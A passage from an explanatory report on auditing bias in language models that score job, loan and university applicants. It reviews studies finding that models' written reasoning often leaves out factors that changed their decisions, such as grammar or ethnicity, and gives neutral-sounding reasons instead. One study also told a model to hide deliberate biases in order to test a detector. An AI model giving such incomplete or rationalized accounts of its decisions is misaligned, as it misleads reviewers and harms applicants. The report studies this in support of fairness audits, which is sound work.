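| Difference in average scores | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The rank-biserial correlation pairs every member of one group with every member of another. It equals the share of pairs in which the first group's member scores higher minus the share in which the second group's member does.

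Averages probably did badly for résumés because a few very low scores pulled them down. Suppose four applicants from group A score 80, 80, 80 and 20, while four from group B score 70, 70, 70 and 50. Both groups average 65, so there is no average gap. But group A has the higher score in 12 of 16 pairs, which gives a rank-biserial correlation of 0.50 (12/16 − 4/16), and an employer who interviews the top three will see only group A applicants. The essay scores were more evenly spread, so averages worked better for them.

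When Cyberey and colleagues counted only qualified candidates, the correlation between the average gap and the selection gap was −0.02 for résumés and 0.70 for essays. Some of the more biased résumé-screening models also tended to score as fairer on the usual measures.

The rank-biserial correlation has a built-in advantage in this comparison because, like choosing the top candidates, it depends on who outscores whom. It can still mislead when there are very few places, because it gives pairs near the bottom of the ranking as much weight as pairs near the top. An employer that knows how many people it will interview can avoid this problem by applying that cutoff to the test scores and comparing who gets through.

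## Whether the written explanation shows what moved the number

A company that uses a model to judge applicants may have someone read the model's reasons before accepting its decision. This protects applicants only if the reasons include whatever changed the result. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that didn't. Incomplete explanations are harder to catch, because a reviewer can question only the reasons the explanation includes.

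### Searching for factors that models don't mention

*Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automated search for missing reasons. It tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The models wrote out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then accepted or rejected each applicant. The search had five steps:

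1. OpenAI's o3 model read 30 varied applications of each type, but none of the decisions, and listed details that might influence a biased person, such as gender or writing style.
2. Another model wrote pairs of applications that were meant to differ in only one of these details. A third model checked samples of the pairs, and the researchers dropped 42% of the candidate factors because too many pairs also differed in other ways.
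3. Each tested model judged some of the original applications. If its reasoning cited a factor more than 30% of the time, the search dropped that factor for that model.
4. The model then judged both versions in each pair, starting with about 200 pairs per factor. A factor passed if the changed decisions favored one version more often than chance could explain, after a correction for the number of factors.
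5. If the reasoning cited the factor in more than 30% of the pairs with changed decisions, the search dropped it. Repeating a detail from the application didn't count as citing it, but using it as a reason did.

For Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the search began with 152 factors. It dropped 131 because the model cited them too often and 17 because they had no clear effect, which left 4.

The researchers checked the method by telling Gemma 3 27B to favor certain loan applicants and hide it. The search found 34 of 40 such hidden biases and correctly left out all 40 biases that the model was told to state openly.

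### Ordinary reasons for different decisions

The table shows the factors that influenced hiring and loan decisions but rarely appeared in the reasoning.

| Decision | Version favored | Models affected | Increase in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female applicant | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicant | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Fluent in Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
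| Loan | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loan | Ethnic minority applicant | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loan | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loan | Correct English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loan | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |

About a third of the study's 95% intervals include zero, but the method used to calculate them treats the two versions as unrelated groups, which makes the intervals too wide. The tests on matched pairs are better evidence that the effects exist, though the size of the effects is less certain. The researchers call their estimates lower bounds because the search was so strict, but keeping only significant results also tends to select overestimates.

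In one pair of loan applications, Li Wei, a 52-year-old dental hygienist with an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584, asked for $3,064 for legal expenses. Gemma 3 12B approved the version in correct English, citing Li Wei's low debts, stable profession and small loan. It rejected the version with grammatical errors, citing the low credit score. The score was the same in both versions, and the errors were not given as a reason for the rejection.

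A reviewer who saw only the rejection would have little reason to object, because 584 is a low score and the bias is in how much weight the model gave it.

This pair alone can't show that grammar mattered, because the models' replies included some randomness. Across 2,191 pairs, correct English raised Gemma's approval rate by 3.5 points. The reported significance level implies that about 220 pairs received different decisions, with roughly 150 favoring correct English and 70 favoring the version with errors. So grammar probably changed the decision in at least a third of those 220 pairs, but Gemma cited it in only 1%.

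The facts about the applicant stayed the same, so this is a framing effect. It could still disadvantage people who learned English as adults, because they make more grammatical errors on average.

Claude Sonnet 4's reasons contrasted even more in its decisions about Andre Thompson, a janitor who reported earning $156,564 and applied for a $115,486 motorcycle loan. When the application described Thompson as Caucasian, Claude rejected the loan, citing possible fraud and an implausible income for a janitor. When it described him as African American, Claude approved the loan, citing the same income as strong. A reviewer might well have praised the rejection for seeming more careful. Stating a minority ethnicity raised Claude's approval rate by 6 percentage points overall, but Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the changed pairs.

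Some of the other effects may have explanations other than bias. In the formal-tone example, the casual applicant wanted a vacation to relax and have "some great times", while the formal one wanted a "much-needed" vacation with family. A lender might reasonably find the second purpose more sympathetic. Speaking Spanish can also be a useful skill at work. But in a small follow-up on four models, Spanish raised hiring rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points while French and German had little effect, so the models may have been responding to ethnicity and not just to language skills. None of these results was significant after correction.

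Karvonen and Marks, whose résumés the hiring test reused, also report that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for racially biased decisions.

### What the reasoning does reveal

In the loan test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's explanations cited 104 of the 107 factors that significantly changed its decisions, and those of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, cited 96 of 99, or about 97% for each model. But many of these are factors any lender would discuss, and a factor counted as cited if it appeared in more than 30% of the changed pairs, so a reviewer could still miss an influential factor in many individual cases.

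QwQ's training in reasoning did not leave it with fewer hidden biases, since both models had three. In earlier research, reasoning models were better at reporting the influence of artificial hints. For example, when a prompt said that a Stanford professor favored an answer, they reported the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Such a hint is easy to notice and report, but the effect of an applicant's name may be harder for a model to identify.

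Models' explanations also tended to mention some very large effects. Strong English raised the acceptance rate in one hiring test by 21.5 points, and the model mentioned it in 79% of its explanations. Living near the job raised another model's acceptance rate by 20 points, and that model's explanations always mentioned it. Explanations may therefore be a better guide to the main reasons for a decision than to small biases that affect a few borderline applicants.

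A mention of race in the explanation doesn't show whether race affected the decision either. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' race far more than the other models did. In university admissions, it wrote that a student called Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority and would add diversity. In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. The search counted such denials as citing the factor, so it would have missed a bias that Grok explicitly denied, as would a reviewer who trusted the denial.

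### Biased selections with unbiased rationales

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) compared answers with explanations on a larger scale. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given tasks based on 200 stereotypes and had to select an answer and explain it in writing. Three other model runs judged, by majority vote, whether each explanation endorsed the stereotype. The table shows the 7,959 replies in which the answer and explanation could be compared.

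| | Unbiased rationale | Biased rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased selection | 2,827 (35.5%) | 240 (3.0%) |
| Biased selection | 2,483 (31.2%) | 2,409 (30.3%) |

The selection and the rationale did not match in 34.2% of replies, nearly always because the selection was biased and the rationale was not. A biased rationale was a reliable sign of a biased selection, which accompanied it 91% of the time, but 47% of unbiased rationales also came with a biased selection. Someone who read only the rationales would have missed half of the biased selections.

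These selections were answers to benchmark questions, not credit ratings or hiring scores, and they don't always express what a model believes. Some tasks made the model choose between two options, so it could pick the stereotyped one and then explain that the stereotype was unfounded. Gan and colleagues therefore attribute the disagreement to their test format and don't treat it as proof that the rationales hid the models' real views.

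The judges also made mistakes. In a sample chosen for its difficulty, their verdicts matched the final human verdicts 76% of the time for rationales and 95% for selections. These errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because biased selections with unbiased rationales outnumbered the reverse for every model on every task.

### Whether biased reasoning leads to biased answers

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer only if the reasoning comes first. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested five small open models on questions from the bias test BBQ and used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to judge whether the models' reasoning was biased.

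Rajwal and colleagues found that the correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias they tested. For age, nationality and social class, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. They conclude that models that give biased answers don't always show biased reasoning.

The correlation probably understates the connection. The study counted every wrong answer as biased, even when the model had misread the question or chosen an answer that went against the stereotype. Mistakes by the judging model would also weaken the correlation. Even so, the result fits with earlier research on BBQ by Turpin and colleagues, as described in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026). In that research, models often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the characteristic that had influenced them.

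Rajwal and colleagues also gave the models reasoning to use in their answers. Unbiased reasoning that a model had written itself generally made its answers fairer, and biased reasoning made them less fair. Unbiased reasoning from a different model helped less. Reasoning can therefore influence an answer even if it doesn't mention everything else that influenced it. But the reasoning may already state or imply the answer, in which case the model only has to copy it.

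Asking for reasoning made some of the five models fairer and others less fair, so a company can't assume that a model that gives reasons with its score is less biased than one that gives only a score.

### When one model's wording becomes another model's score

Biased wording can also change a score when one model summarizes a résumé and a second model scores the summary. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Tails* (2026) with nearly a million summaries by GPT-4o mini and three open models. They attached eight names to each invented résumé, a man's and a woman's from each of four racial groups.

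Each summary had four sentences. The first three described the applicant's experience, and the fourth explained how well it suited the job. The instructions required neutral pronouns, and almost none of the summaries included a name. The second model therefore scored the applicant without being told their race or gender.

The average length and tone of the summaries hardly differed between groups. The factual sentences also stayed fairly stable, but a few evaluative sentences changed a lot. For example, Llama's summary of one applicant for a chief executive job included praise for "the ability to direct staff" when the applicant had an Asian woman's name, and for "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" when the name was a Black man's.

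A program that rates how active and self-directed a person sounds, from 0 to 1, gave the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90. That gap seems huge for two fairly similar descriptions, and a human reviewer would probably not consider either one biased. Still, differences in these ratings were associated with differences in the scores that followed.

GPT-4o mini and Gemma then scored each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10, based on either the full résumé, only the evaluative sentence or the whole summary. The table shows the results for summaries written by Gemma. The flip rates assume a pass mark of 6.

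| Scoring model | Text it read | Average range across eight names | Applicants whose scores differed by 2 points or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
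| Gemma | Whole summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the models scored full résumés, there were small but significant differences between groups, with White men tending to score lowest. When the models saw only the evaluative sentence, these differences nearly vanished, but individual scores became less stable. If two applicants score 7 and 5 under one set of names and 5 and 7 under another, the average is 6 both times, but with a pass mark of 6, a different person gets the interview. An impact ratio could be perfect even if this happened to many applicants.

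Whole summaries were much less of a problem. Compared with full résumés, they lowered GPT-4o mini's flip rate and raised Gemma's by only 1.5 percentage points. But the evaluative sentence still mattered when its wording changed a lot. Of the tenth of applications where it changed most, 15.2% had scores that differed by at least 2 points when the model read the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the résumé.

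It is less clear that race or gender caused the instability. Nghiem and colleagues generated every summary twice with the same name, changing only a setting called the random seed. Of the cases where changing the name caused an extreme change in the evaluative sentence, 72% to 88% were also unstable when only the seed changed. In the three open models, a new name caused large changes more often than a new seed did, but GPT-4o mini showed little difference.

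They also found that large changes were less common between names from the same racial group, and took this as evidence that demographics mattered. But the two names from each group shared a surname, so switching between them changed less of the prompt. Comparing several full names typical of White men would show how much instability comes from changing any name. The range across eight names should also be compared with that baseline.

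Because of this overlap with random variation, an employer could summarize each résumé twice under the same name to flag about three quarters of the applications most sensitive to a change of name. A person could then review those. This check doesn't require knowing anyone's race or gender, but it wouldn't detect a bias that consistently lowered one group's scores.

### What reviewers do with explanations

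Reviewers can also fail to act on a bias that an explanation reveals. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested people who made decisions with help from a biased model. Explanations helped them recognize unfairness when the model used a protected trait such as gender directly, but not when it used a proxy. But the explanations also made people's decisions less equal between men and women, apparently because people became more likely to accept the model's biases.

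The explanations in that study did not come from a language model. Reviewing a language model's explanations may be harder, because the text can leave out the trait entirely and offer a sensible reason instead. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls it rationalization bias when a model regularly gives such persuasive but inaccurate reasons.

An explanation that a model gives after the score is set is especially weak evidence of what moved the score. The prompts in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* state a decision and ask only for a justification, so the model has to defend a choice it didn't make. A model could justify a biased score in the same way.

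Explanations are more useful in a bias audit when the auditor has them for both sides of a counterfactual swap. *Faithful or Fabricated?* proposes changing an irrelevant cue and checking that both the decision and the explanation stay the same. This check would have shown that Claude assessed the janitor's income in two different ways. Auditors still need to compare the decisions or scores directly, because a model could give the same reasons both times but different numbers.
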